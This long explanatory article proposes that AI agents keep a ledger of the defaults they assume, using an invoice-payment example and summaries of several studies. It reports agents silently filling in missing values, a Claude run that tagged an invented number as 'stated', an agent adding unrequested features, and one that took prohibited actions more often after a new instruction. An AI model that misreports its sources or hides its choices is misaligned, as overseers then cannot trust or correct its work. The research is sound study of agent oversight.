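The clearest evidence about unstated assumptions comes from an experiment by Wen and colleagues. They took questions from three sets used to test deep research agents and wrote up to four incomplete versions of each. One version left out the scope, another replaced technical terms with vague ones (a named species became "a fungus"), a third dropped the user's preferences, such as a request for a comparison, and a fourth removed all three kinds of information. Three agents answered the complete and incomplete versions, and a judge model scored every answer on how well it answered the complete question.

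Removing all the details lowered scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the question set. Removing only the scope or the technical terms also lowered scores in most cases, while removing preferences usually made less difference. One question was about the inhaled drug tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of the operation, the agent wrote mainly about patients coughing up blood from the lungs, and its score halved.

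For the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the share of cited documents that supported the claims did not change significantly. A reader who checked the references in the tranexamic acid report could find that they supported its claims, even though the report was about the wrong patients.

When all the details were removed, the agents gave no sign of noticing a gap in 48% to 93% of runs. They stated an assumption and carried on in 6% to 51% of runs, and asked the user in 0.2% to 18%. Another model assigned these labels, but they closely matched the researchers' own labels on a sample of 192 answers.

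The assumptions entered early, in the agents' search queries. With scope removed, fewer of the words in those queries came from the user's question, and more came from neither the question nor anything the agents had retrieved. These unsourced words, probably drawn from training, determined which documents the agents found, and the reports then relied on those documents.

The study's design partly explains the fall in scores, since no agent could reliably reconstruct details that the researchers had deleted. Not every deletion mattered, either. When the researchers removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema, the answer still got full marks. The agents' silence about their assumptions is more revealing than the lower scores. But stating an assumption did not repair the answer, and in three of the four conditions, runs with a stated assumption lost more quality than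 runs without one. The researchers suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when the question is very unclear, so those runs would have been harder to begin with.

### The missing rate

None of this work shows how often deployed agents make errors through silent defaults. Wen and colleagues created the gaps themselves, as did researchers who gave coding agents deliberately vague tasks. The 43.3% figure from Pysklo and colleagues combines several kinds of wrong value, and the tests of units and clocks mostly measure skill.

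Researchers can't get the rate from ordinary records either. A payment log shows that the agent entered US dollars, but not whether the user asked for them, the agent found them on the invoice, or the model filled them in. Complaints cover only the errors people noticed. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a random sample of finished tasks, with the original instructions and everything the agent looked up. They would have to identify each value the model had filled in, perhaps using a monitor that looks for hidden decisions, and then ask the users what they had wanted.

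## What a ledger entry should contain

An agent makes many choices while it fills in one bank form, from the order of the fields to the currency. A list of all of them would be useless, so a ledger needs a rule for what counts. Wu gives a precise one for AssumptionMiner, a system that lists the assumptions in code that a language model has written. In this definition, an implicit assumption meets three conditions:

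- The user's prompt does not state it.
- The code behaves as if it were true.
- At least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt, but would make the code behave in a meaningfully different way.

A difference is meaningful if it shows in the code's behavior on at least one input that the prompt allows.

### Deciding what counts

The same rule works for payments. If an agent pays the Toronto invoice in Canadian dollars, the currency is an assumption, because US dollars would also fit the instruction and would send a different amount. The 1,500 is not an assumption, because the buyer stated it. Nor is the order in which the agent fills in the fields, because any order produces the same payment. Most of an agent's small choices don't affect the result, so requiring a meaningful alternative keeps the ledger short.

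*TestJack*, a method for auditing coding benchmarks, counts a requirement as explicit only if the auditor can quote a clause that states it (*TestJack* (2026)). By this test, the currency is an assumption, because the buyer's instruction doesn't mention one. The quotation must also support the value the agent used. The buyer did write 05/04/2027, but nothing in the instruction shows that the day comes before the month, so 5 April is still an assumption.

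*TestJack* also treats an unstated requirement as inferable if most of the tested models meet it without being told. That may be fair for grading a benchmark, but it would be a bad reason to leave an entry out of a ledger. Models share defaults, such as quoting prices in US dollars, and a shared default can still be wrong for this buyer.

Wu's rule also lets in trivia. One example in the paper is a request to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o's seven-line answer contained four assumptions. One was to return the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers, which would break any program expecting the numbers. Another was to return an empty list when no pair existed, which matters only if somebody runs the code on a list without one. A third was to use a fast method that needs more memory. Performance choices like that make up 151 of the 676 assumptions in Wu's benchmark,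 although they may change nothing except speed and memory use.

A buyer needs the stricter test of whether the default is material, meaning that they would care about the difference. The wording of the payment reference passes Wu's test because the supplier can see it, but the buyer probably doesn't care about it unless the supplier's software matches payments to invoices by reference. The agent has to guess what the buyer cares about, though it can at least calculate a difference in money. At the exchange rates used earlier, the choice between Canadian and US dollars makes a difference of £334.

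### A ledger for code

Wu's main example is a request for a system that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token. The generated code made two choices that the prompt hadn't asked for. It protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break easily, and it kept its list of sessions in memory, so a restart would lose them.

AssumptionMiner stores each assumption in a record with one of six categories, a description, a reason, at least one alternative and the relevant lines of code. The record also has a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a severity of low, medium or high, which a person can override. For the passwords, the description is that the code uses MD5, and the first alternative is bcrypt, a stronger method.

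| Category | Example | Tasks with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | The list is never empty | 86% |
| Error policy | The function returns "False" when something fails | 81% |
| Performance | A faster method is worth the extra memory | 76% |
| Data format | The user wants positions, not numbers | 75% |
| Persistence | Sessions can stay in memory | 4% |
| Security | MD5 is good enough for passwords | 3% |

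The security category is the rarest and probably the most dangerous. A ledger for payments would need its own categories, such as currency, date order and recipient.

AssumptionMiner produces the records by giving a model the user's prompt and the code. It first instructs the model to list every design decision that the prompt doesn't require, with a realistic alternative for each, and then to put these into the record format. In the paper's procedure, the model writes the records after the code is finished, although Wu describes them as a product of code generation. The reason in each record is therefore a reconstruction, like the explanation Matt Smith's agent gave for the eggs. The alternatives and line numbers are more trustworthy because a developer can check them against the code.

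### How many assumptions the models found

Wu tested the system on 180 short Python tasks, 150 from two standard test sets and 30 new ones. The programs averaged 11 lines. GPT-4o drew up the reference list of 676 assumptions, an average of 3.8 per task. Two developers checked the 111 entries for the new tasks and kept 109. Nobody checked the other 567 in the same way.

The main score, F1, combines recall (the share of reference assumptions that the system found) with precision (the share of its entries that match the reference list). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a system can't score well by listing everything or by listing only the one assumption most likely to match. The best combination of open models had a precision of 0.810 and a recall of 0.823, for an F1 of 0.816.

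That score overstates performance, because an entry counts as correct if it has the right category, whatever its description. A program could do as well without reading any code by listing one assumption in each of the four common categories for every task. The frequencies in the table imply that about 572 of its 720 entries would match, for an F1 of 0.82.

Wu therefore also reports a stricter score, which requires the entry to describe the same decision as the reference. The combined models reached 0.66 on it. This score is approximate because a program did the matching, and its results agreed with human judgment on 24 of 30 sample pairs. GPT-4o reached 0.81 on the stricter score, but it had written the reference list. All these models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better.

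The wording of the request made a large difference. On the 30 new tasks, simply asking a model to list its assumptions gave an F1 of 0.41 on the lenient measure, while the two-step prompt gave 0.59. Asking the model what it would have asked the user before coding gave 0.37, because its questions were often about choices that did not appear in the code.

The models tended to miss assumptions that no specific word in the code pointed to. For example, the line "users = {}" creates an empty table in memory but doesn't mention storage. They also invented assumptions, such as a claim that session tokens expired after an hour when the code contained no expiry. Wu suggests requiring evidence in the code before a model lists a security assumption. For a payment, the equivalent would be to name the form field or tool call that contains the default.

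### Changing one assumption

AssumptionMiner is also designed to let developers reject one assumption without regenerating the whole program. It searches the code for words from the record and uses the program's syntax to narrow the match to a few lines. When the developer replaces MD5 with bcrypt, the system sends the model those lines, five lines of context on either side and the new assumption. It then puts the rewritten lines back into the program.

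On the entries the developers checked, the links pointed to the right lines 57% of the time, compared with 61% for a plain keyword search. Links made by a language model were right 64% of the time.

On average, the revisions changed about 24% of the text, compared with 31% when a model edited the whole program and 55% when it started again from scratch. But only 83% of the revised programs compiled, while every program produced by the other methods did. A program can also compile without working correctly, and Wu did not test whether the revised programs worked.

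Most of the failures came from cascading edits, in which a change to one assumption breaks code linked to another. In the password example, the system replaced MD5 correctly, but a separate assumption about returning "False" for a bad password was attached to the old lines. The system didn't update that assumption, leaving the function inconsistent. Wu proposes rechecking every link after each change but has not tested this.

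The buyer in London could have the same problem. If the agent changes the currency on the form from Canadian to US dollars, it also has to change the cost in the accounts and the currency it stored for the supplier. An entry that points only to the form field would not lead the agent to the other two.

### What depends on an assumption

*Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) addressed this problem by presenting a way for a program to represent the dependencies between its beliefs. In a truth maintenance system, the forerunner of the assumption-based kind described earlier, one component draws conclusions and another records what those conclusions depend on. When a premise fails, the second component withdraws the conclusions that relied on it. It can also trace a contradiction back to the premises responsible, as *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) describes.

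For the Toronto invoice, the record of dependencies might look like this:

| Result | Assumptions it rests on |
|---|---|
| Send £833 | Currency |
| Enter the cost in the accounts | Currency |
| Store the supplier's currency | Currency |
| Schedule the payment for 5 April | Date order |
| Mark the invoice as paid in full and on time | Currency, date order, time zone |

If the buyer replies that the invoice is in US dollars, the agent has to redo everything except the scheduling. If the buyer corrects the date instead, the agent can keep the amount.

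A system like Doyle's treats each statement as either believed or not believed at any one time. In *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986), de Kleer proposed labeling each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds, so that a system could keep conflicting possibilities at once. An agent using this method could record a payment as £833 if the amount is in Canadian dollars, £1,167 if it is in US dollars and £1,500 if it is in pounds. Comparing these figures before paying would show that the currency matters.

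The drawback McAllester points out is that the number of sets can grow exponentially, while a simpler system that considers one set of premises at a time needs time proportional to the size of the problem. The invoice's three gaps produced twelve readings. Ten gaps with three options each would produce 59,049, so an agent would have to use the method only for the few gaps that could matter.

A language model has to write the dependencies down itself. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, tested whether this helps agents that publish software. In their simulated conversations, an agent might check that a software library is safe and remember the result. Many sessions later, the user mentions that somebody has revoked a security key the library depends on, but doesn't mention the library.

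A system called Tether stores each result with the exact versions of everything it depends on, and treats the result as unsettled once any of them fails. Agents using Tether published 0.3% of the items that had failed because of something they depended on, compared with 62% for an agent that stored only separate facts. They also made 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything.

Those figures come from conversations where the dependencies appeared alongside the results. When the dependencies appeared in separate sessions, the failure rate rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. When an agent uses a value, it should therefore record what the value depends on. If the supplier's stored currency had a link to the entry about the invoice, correcting that entry would mark the currency as unsettled, which would prompt next month's agent to look it up again.

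A corrected entry should stay in the ledger, because the agent may already have acted on it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, take this approach to an agent's memory. When a hotel turns out to be full, their system marks the old record of a free room as superseded and any claim based on it as needing verification. If the agent had already decided to use that hotel, the system keeps that decision as history. The researchers supplied the dependency links by hand, so the test does not show that a model could find them.

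Finding what to redo is also easier than redoing it. *MemShift* (2026) points out that build systems, which recompile the parts of a program that a change affects, benefit from this kind of tracking because their rebuilds are deterministic. An agent that repeats a step may pick a different default the second time, so it has to write new entries for that step.

### Writing a value so that it has one meaning

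An entry that reads "dollars" or "05/04" doesn't show which currency or date the agent assumed. Thacker's sample had the same problem with "next Friday". A typed value avoids this by pairing a declared kind, such as a date or a currency, with a standard notation that software can check.

| Kind of value | Standard | Ambiguous | Typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | ISO 4217 | $1,500 | CAD 1500.00 |
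| Date | ISO 8601 | 05/04/2027 | 2027-04-05 |
| Date and time | RFC 3339 | 5 pm on 5 April | 2027-04-05T17:00:00+01:00 |
| Time zone | IANA time zone names | EST | America/Toronto |
| Unit | UCUM | pound | [lb_av] for mass, [lbf_av] for force |
| Locale | BCP 47 | English | en-GB or en-CA |

RFC 3339 is a stricter version of ISO 8601 for timestamps on the internet. The "+01:00" at the end means one hour ahead of universal time, which is correct for London in April. This offset doesn't identify the place, though, and governments sometimes change their clock rules. For a future deadline, the entry should also give the time zone's name, so that software can look up the rules in force on the day.

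ISO 4217 also specifies how many decimal places a currency has. Some payment software takes amounts in the smallest unit, so "1500" with the code CAD could mean 15 dollars. An entry needs to make clear which convention it uses.

In the Unified Code for Units of Measure (UCUM), newton-seconds are "N.s" and pound-force seconds are "[lbf_av].s", which would have distinguished the two units that the Mars Climate Orbiter's software confused. A BCP 47 tag, such as "en-GB", identifies a language and often a region. That tag suggests that dates put the day before the month, but it is poor evidence of currency, since a British buyer can receive invoices in any currency.

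Standards make it clear what the agent chose, but not whether it chose correctly. They also don't cover some gaps, such as which branch of a restaurant the user meant. Few buyers will want to read codes like "[lbf_av]", so the ledger needs plain language too. *Solver Agent* exports its ledger as a data file for software and a report for people.

### Where a value came from

A source tag shows the overseer whether the user stated a value, or the agent looked it up, inferred it or assumed it. The last two are easy to confuse, because an agent can nearly always give a reason for a guess. One workable rule is to call a value inferred only if the evidence leaves no other permissible value. Under this rule, choosing Canadian dollars because the supplier is in Toronto is an assumption, since some Canadian firms bill in US dollars. The £833 is inferred from the 1,500 Canadian dollars and the exchange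 rate, but its tag should show that it is only as reliable as the assumption about the currency.

*SAP* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses more detailed tags to produce training examples for agents that call tools. Every value in a call has a tag that traces it to the starting data, an earlier tool's output, an earlier message or something new from the user. A fifth tag, "fallback", marks a value that replaced one from an unusable source and records which source failed. Recording the failed source would be useful in a ledger too. "No past payment found, so assumed Canadian dollars" gives the buyer more information than "assumed Canadian dollars" and shows where to look.

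A program can assign the tags instead of the agent. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes one that compares each value with the user's input, then with the output of earlier tools, and then checks whether it is a recognizable transformation of either. When the source is unclear, the program assigns a cautious label, in some cases after querying a language model. On the Toronto invoice, "1500" would match the instruction. If "CAD" matched nothing, the program could flag it as assumed even though the agent had never registered a choice.

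Matching can also hide an assumption. If the agent had seen another supplier's invoice in Canadian dollars, "CAD" would match that invoice and look like the result of a lookup. The date 2027-04-05 could pass as something the buyer stated, because it is a recognizable transformation of 05/04/2027. *TRACER* (2026), a system for tracing the sources of an agent's answers, has a rule that would help with the date. Each record must include the exact source text and specify how the answer relates to it, for example as a quotation or an inference. An entry with "05/04/2027" next to "5 April", marked as an interpretation, would show the buyer what the agent had added.

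### The ledger for the invoice

The buyer also has to know what the agent could have chosen instead. *Brain API* (2026), which describes a control system for agents, compares a record that includes the rejected options with an ordinary log of one proposal and its approval. The log was enough to answer two of six audit questions, and the fuller record was enough to answer all six. The score means little, because the developers chose the questions and two of them were about alternatives, but nobody can recover the rejected options from a log that omits them.

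Other fields describe the consequences. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, the record of a tool call should include the later steps that used its output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists whether an agent's action can be reversed among the minimum fields to record. A payment can usually be reversed only for a limited time, so the entry should also tell the buyer the deadline.

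Suppose the buyer gives the instruction on Wednesday 31 March 2027. The agent finds neither the invoice nor a past payment, and schedules 1,500 Canadian dollars for 10 am London time on Monday 5 April. The bank lets customers cancel a scheduled payment until 5 pm on the previous working day, Friday 2 April. The ledger might read as follows.

| Field | Currency | Date | Time zone |
|---|---|---|---|
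| User's words | "1,500" | "05/04/2027" | "5 pm" |
| Value | CAD 1500.00 | 2027-04-05 | Europe/London |
| Alternatives | USD (costs £1,167 instead of £833) or GBP (costs £1,500) | 2027-05-04 | America/Toronto (10 pm in London) |
| Source tag | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Reason | Supplier is in Toronto; no invoice or past payment found | Buyer is in London, where the day usually comes first | Buyer is in London |
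| Affected action | Amount sent, cost in the accounts, supplier's stored currency | Day of payment | None while the payment is set for 10 am |
| Reversibility | Buyer can cancel before the deadline; later, a second payment can cover a shortfall | Buyer can cancel before the deadline; later, the money has gone up to 29 days early | Not applicable |
| Correct by | 5 pm in London, Friday 2 April | 5 pm in London, Friday 2 April | No deadline |
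| If nobody replies | Payment goes ahead | Payment goes ahead | Payment goes ahead |

The deadline for correcting the currency falls three days before the payment. A buyer who plans to check on Monday morning will be too late to cancel, and could not have learned this from the original instruction.

Choosing Canadian dollars also limits the harm from a wrong guess, because at these exchange rates they give the smallest of the three payments. If the guess is wrong, the buyer has underpaid and can send the rest, though possibly late. If the agent had wrongly assumed pounds, the buyer would have had to ask the supplier for a refund.

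The time zone is not material under this plan, so the agent could omit it or list it as a minor assumption. If the agent later moved the payment to 6 pm in London, the time zone would become material, so the agent has to repeat the test whenever the plan changes.

Whoever sets up the agent decides what goes in the last row. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a ledger for personal assistants that keeps the assistant's proposals "pending" until the user accepts them. Before an action with outside effects, the system checks the ledger and requires the user to confirm any pending proposal the action relies on. Under that rule, the agent would not pay the supplier until the buyer had confirmed the currency, so the entry would work as a clarifying question. In the ledger above, the payment goes ahead if the buyer doesn't respond, which is convenient if the agent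 guessed the currency correctly.

Few buyers will read nine rows about a routine payment. The agent could keep the full table for software and auditors and send the buyer one message: "I assumed the invoice is in Canadian dollars. Tell me by 5 pm on Friday if it is in US dollars or pounds."

The ledger may also need entries that nobody could predict from the instruction. An international payment form often has a field for who pays the transfer fees. If the two sides share them, the supplier may receive slightly less than 1,500 dollars and treat the invoice as unpaid. The agent discovers that the instruction left this out only when it reaches the field, so it has to keep adding to the ledger as it works.

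## Whether agents disclose their defaults when told to

The easiest way to get a ledger is to ask for one in the agent's instructions. OpenAI publishes wording about assumptions for developers to copy. In a test with engineering briefs, an agent told to state its assumptions did so every time, whether its work was right or wrong, so the statements gave little help in finding the errors.

### What OpenAI tells developers to ask for

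For GPT-5, OpenAI suggested telling a coding agent not to ask people to confirm or clarify assumptions, "as you can always adjust later". The agent should instead pick the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and "document it for the user's reference after you finish acting". This makes sense for code, because a programmer can usually undo an edit. With the Toronto invoice, the agent would have already sent the money by the time it documented which currency it had assumed.

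The wording for the current models is more careful. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* includes a prompt telling the model to "make reasonable, reversible assumptions to carry work forward and state them". Another tells it to flag its assumptions and to stop for clarification before irreversible or destructive actions. An agent following these prompts should ask about the currency before it sends the money. But if it only schedules the payment, it might treat its assumption about the currency as reversible, since the buyer can cancel until Friday.

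The main purpose of these prompts is to keep the agent working. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger of the two models, may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. The guide also mentions a tool that lets the model ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The agent could use it to ask about the currency while it finds the supplier's bank details.

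According to the guide, the final answer has to make sense on its own because progress updates are collapsed once it appears. Song and colleagues found that the better models mentioned their assumptions as they worked. A user who reads only the final answer in such an interface would miss those assumptions.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, a model should look for the answer in the context or a trusted source before asking the user, and weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. The spec lists a financial transaction as one example of an irreversible side effect that a wrong assumption could cause. Instead of asking a trivial question, a model may do better to state an assumption that the user can correct.

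The examples show how much this leaves to the model's judgment. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and invite the user to correct it if they meant another Rochester. Asking first counts as a violation. If a user asks who is on the roster of the Giants, the model should ask which team, unless it knows something about the user that makes the team clear. Both names are ambiguous, and the text gives no rule for telling the two cases apart.

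The same document asks models to volunteer anything about their actions that a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential. When there is a lot to report, the model should summarize the key points and offer a detailed record on request. This is close to sending the buyer one message about the currency and providing the full ledger if asked.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a later update to the *Model Spec*, in August 2026, that covered false premises, teenage users and the limits of a model's abilities, along with some smaller edits. The summary doesn't mention the guideline on assumptions. In March 2026 OpenAI had described the *Model Spec* as partly a target, not a claim that its models "already behave this way perfectly today".

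### An agent with nowhere to write

In one *Model Spec* example, a developer asks the model to translate some Python code into JavaScript and reply with nothing but valid code. JavaScript can run in a browser or on a server, and the developer hasn't specified which. The recommended reply begins with a comment that the code is for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so the model can state its assumption and still return only valid code.

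A payment form usually has no place to mark a value as assumed. A currency field, for example, may accept only a three-letter code. The agent can instead state the assumption next to the tool call, if the software permits it, or in a closing message.

In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, Pandey (2026) counted how often agents write anything when they act. Each of the 52 scenarios gave the agent two contradictory pieces of background and a vague task. In one, a note about the user recorded that all recent software releases had gone to an old server address, while the developer's written procedure required a new one. The user's message was "Initiate the deployment process." The agent's only tool had a single field, for the address.

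Three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B, produced 1,383 runs. They acted through a tool call in 887 runs, and in 876 of those they wrote no text. In 89% of all runs, including those where the agent only had to write a reply, the agent gave the user no sign of the contradiction. It named the contradiction or justified its choice in about 5% of runs, and stopped to ask in about 6%.

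Pandey concludes that disclosure was "structurally unavailable" to an agent that acted through a tool. That is slightly too strong, because the models wrote text next to the call in 11 runs. But they clearly didn't do so habitually, and the tool had no field that prompted them to disclose. The scenarios were also single exchanges. In a product, the agent usually gets the tool's result back and then writes a closing message, so it could disclose its defaults there, although for a payment that may be too late.

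These rates are for agents that were not told to disclose anything. The scenarios also gave the agent conflicting values, each from a source, rather than leaving a value missing. The result is still relevant to silent defaults because the agent had to choose a value on the user's behalf. It may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026, which are much larger than the models tested.

When the contradiction was about a fact or a procedure, all three models followed the developer's text more often if it appeared closer to the task. No user would consider this placement relevant, and an agent that recorded its choice in a ledger would be unlikely to give it as the reason.

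Pandey then added an instruction that the developer's procedure must take precedence over the user's stored preferences. This made GPT-OSS-20B follow the procedure more often, but reduced the number of runs in which it disclosed the conflict from 36 to 16, out of about 155 each time. In the Llama models, disclosure increased, from 15 runs to 22 in the smaller model and from 3 to 7 in the larger one.

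GPT-OSS-20B disclosed conflicts mostly by stopping to ask, and it never wrote text alongside a tool call, so its disclosure fell when it acted more often instead of asking. In scenarios where the user's stored notes prohibited an action that the procedure required, such as deleting accounts, the model took the action in 28% of runs before the new instruction and 90% afterwards. A developer who tells a payment agent which source to trust could lose some of its warnings in the same way, even if the instruction doesn't mention disclosure.

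### Fifty engineering briefs

*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* is a more direct test because its agents were told to state their assumptions. Topology optimization is a way to design stiff parts with a limited amount of material. An engineer specifies the available space, the material, the supports and the loads, and software works out where the material should go. The agents had to turn a written brief into that specification.

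The researchers wrote 50 briefs. Forty were complete, seven lacked a fact that would change the design, and three had no valid solution, so the agent should refuse them. One of the incomplete briefs was for a robot's sensor arm with a 2-kilogram camera at the end. It didn't specify which way gravity acted, or where and how the arm was attached to the robot.

The main agent was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6.1-Sol. The table shows the most relevant conditions. A right outcome is either a specification that matches the intended problem or a correct refusal.

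| What the agent did | Right outcomes out of 50 | Wrong specifications delivered as finished | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the specification directly from the brief, without tools | 37 | 1 | Not allowed |
| Used design tools, and had to assume missing values and state them | 44 | 6 | Not allowed |
| Did the same and put a source tag on every item | 42 | 8 | Not allowed |
| Used design tools and could ask questions | 50 | 0 | 59 |
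| Used source tags and could ask only about items tagged "assumed" | 47 | 3 | 6 |

In the second condition, the agent was told to choose a reasonable value wherever the brief gave none, and to end by stating any assumptions it had made. It delivered 47 specifications and refused the three impossible briefs. It mentioned an assumption in all 47 closing messages, and listed the guessed values in the messages for the six wrong specifications. This is about as good a result as one could hope for on whether an agent will disclose its assumptions when told to.

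Some of the guesses led to flawed designs even though they were stated. Under the intended load, one of the six designs deformed more than two and a half times as much as the correct design. Another had effectively no material where the load acted. An engineer who read the closing messages carefully might have caught both flaws, but no engineers took part in the study.

The agent without tools delivered only one wrong specification. Telling an agent to assume may plausibly lead to more bad guesses, but this comparison can't establish that. The agent without tools often produced an invalid specification or refused an incomplete brief, so it had fewer opportunities to deliver a wrong one. The tools and the feedback also differed between the two conditions.

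### Using the flag as an alarm

An overseer with 47 specifications to check might want to read only those where the agent admitted to an assumption. The agent admitted to one in every closing message, so those messages don't help the overseer choose. The researchers therefore looked in two other places. They searched the free-text notes inside each specification for words beginning with "assum", and they looked at the source tags, which the agent used to label each item as stated in the brief, derived from numbers in the brief, or assumed.

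The table treats each signal as an alarm. The last column is the share of flagged specifications that were actually wrong.

| Signal | Wrong ones flagged | Right ones flagged | Specifications to check | Share of flags that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing message mentions an assumption | 6 of 6 | 41 of 41 | 47 | 13% |
| Notes mention an assumption | 5 of 6 | 19 of 41 | 24 | 21% |
| An item other than the material is tagged "assumed" | 8 of 8 | 25 of 39 | 33 | 24% |
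| Any item is tagged "assumed" | 8 of 8 | 38 of 39 | 46 | 17% |

An overseer who uses the notes to decide which specifications to check reads 24 of them and finds five errors, or about one for every five checks. Checking every specification would take about eight checks per error. Using the notes saves work, but the overseer never reads one of the six wrong specifications.

An overseer who checks only the tagged specifications reads 33 of the 47 and finds all eight errors, which only reduces the work from about six checks per error to four. It is encouraging that none of the 14 untagged specifications was wrong, but 14 is far too few to conclude that untagged work is safe. In a repeat on 20 of the briefs, all seven wrong specifications were tagged, but so were nine of the ten right ones, so the tags would have been nearly useless for choosing what to check.

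The last two rows differ because of how the agent labelled stiffness values. Many briefs named an alloy without giving its stiffness, so the agent looked the number up and tagged it "assumed". Counting those tags puts all but one of the specifications on the overseer's list. Handbook values for the same alloy vary slightly, and the study accepted any stiffness within 3% of the reference. Most of these assumptions were therefore real but not material, and a ledger limited to material assumptions would have left them out.

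When an agent flags a specification it got right, the entry is still accurate, because the agent did assume something. An accurate ledger can therefore be a poor warning of errors, since it shows where the agent guessed but not which guesses were bad. To identify the bad ones, the overseer needs to know something the agent doesn't, as the buyer in London probably does about the supplier's currency.

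The table may also understate how useful the tags are to someone who reads them. In each of the eight wrong specifications, the agent had put an "assumed" tag on an item that was wrong, so an engineer who read only the tagged items would have read a wrong item every time. The study counted specifications, so it doesn't show how much time this would save.

Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, was more selective in the condition that combined tags with questions. Not counting tags on materials, it tagged something as assumed in only seven of its 44 correct specifications. Two of its three errors were on items it had tagged as assumed. The third came from a brief that specified only "steel" for a part. Claude entered a stiffness of 210,000, which is correct in newtons per square millimeter, but the specification used kilonewtons for force, so the steel was a thousand times too stiff. Claude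 had tagged the number as stated in the brief, although it did not appear there.

A check that doesn't depend on the agent's own account did better in one respect. The researchers wrote a program that flagged any position or force value in a specification that it couldn't trace to the brief through simple arithmetic. Among the 47 specifications in the second condition, it flagged three of the six wrong ones and only one of the 41 right ones. One of those three catches was partly luck, because the flagged number was correct and the error was elsewhere.

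The program missed the other three errors because they either used numbers from the brief or added unrequested features sized from those numbers. It would likewise miss a wrong guess about the date order on the invoice.

All of these percentages are based on six or eight errors. The researchers also wrote the briefs and decided what counted as wrong. One author judged 41 disputed specifications from the original experiment. The other judged them again without seeing those verdicts and agreed on 33. The exact rates could easily change with another set of briefs, but the overlap between flagged and correct specifications is too large to be explained by borderline judgments.

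### Tagging a guess without asking about it

Letting the agent ask questions removed all the remaining errors, but someone had to answer its 59 questions. Fourteen were about the seven incomplete briefs, and the other 45 were about 26 of the complete ones. The researchers didn't check whether the answer to each of those 45 was already in the brief, so some of them may have been reasonable questions.

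The perfect score is also a best case, because a script answered the questions using the reference solution and supplied the missing facts when none of the agent's proposed options was right. A real engineer might be unsure or answer incompletely. With the same permission to ask, Claude asked only seven questions, none of them about a complete brief, and delivered four wrong specifications. A question could have prevented two of them. The other two were unit errors like the one with the steel.

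Source tags may help cut unnecessary questions, because the agent can ask only about the values it tagged as assumed. Under this restriction, Codex asked six questions, none of them about a complete brief. However, three specifications that had been right when it could ask freely were wrong.

In all three cases, Codex had tagged the incorrect item as assumed but hadn't asked about it. For a gearbox bracket, its guess left effectively no material to carry the load. For a camera mount, it guessed how much material to allow and used about a third more than intended. For a television bracket, whose brief was complete, it added solid pads and a plate that nobody had asked for.

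Wen and colleagues also saw research agents recognize that something was missing and go ahead anyway. The engineering study shows more precisely where the process broke down. The agent had correctly tagged these values as its own assumptions and had permission to ask about them, so a better detector of assumptions would not have helped with these three errors.

The wording of the prompt may have contributed. It said the agent "may" ask about a tagged item if the item changed the design, so the agent had to judge that the item did and then choose to ask. The results don't show which of these steps went wrong. Telling the agent to ask about every tagged item would avoid both decisions but could bring back many of the needless questions.

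### Asking for a statement or requiring a field

The study's tags were closer to a required field, because the prompt told the agent that every item must have a tag and a tool listed any untagged items. In those conditions, the agents tagged every item in every specification they delivered. However, they were still only following instructions, since the software would have accepted a specification with missing tags.

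The polite request for assumptions at the end of the task also got a response every time. The advantage of a field is that if every value needs a tag, a program can easily detect a missing one. An overseer who reads a list of three assumptions at the end can't tell whether there was a fourth.

A developer could apply this to the invoice by adding a required field for the currency's source tag to the payment tool. This would give the agent a place to disclose its default when it acts, which the tools in Pandey's scenarios did not provide. If the tool also held any payment marked "assumed" for confirmation, the currency would be checked even if the agent chose not to ask about it.

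*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* describes a similar rule that would require an agent to resolve, before release, every assumed item that changes the design. The researchers haven't tested it, and they warn that it could add friction without improving the specification. OpenAI similarly recommends putting an agent's permissions in a structured record that software can enforce, with fields such as a maximum cost and a list of allowed tools.

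A required field covers only the values the developer thought to include, so a tool with a source field for the currency might not have one for the transfer fees. A field can also contain a false answer, as Claude's tag on the steel did. If the agent wrongly marks the currency as "stated", the tool releases the payment, and the buyer has less reason to check it than without the field. A program that compares the tag with the buyer's instruction could catch that mistake.

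## Training agents to keep the ledger

An agent that records its defaults only because a prompt or form requires it may stop when the prompt or form changes. Developers could instead train the model to record them without being told to. The usual method for agents is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in higher-scoring attempts more likely.

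Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains agents to record the defaults they assume. The closest work trains models to list the possible meanings of a question, to ask about missing details, or to admit mistakes and broken rules.

### Why a silent guess earns full reward

Suppose a developer uses the Toronto invoice as a training task, with a reward of 1 for the right payment and 0 for anything else. The agent guesses Canadian dollars, which is right in 60% of such tasks. It earns 0.6 on average whether or not it records the guess in the ledger, so the reward doesn't encourage recording it. If the agent stops to ask and the training setup has no user to answer, it earns 0.

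Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, point out that standard tests for coding agents have the same flaw. An agent that makes a lucky guess about a missing requirement scores as well as one that would have asked.

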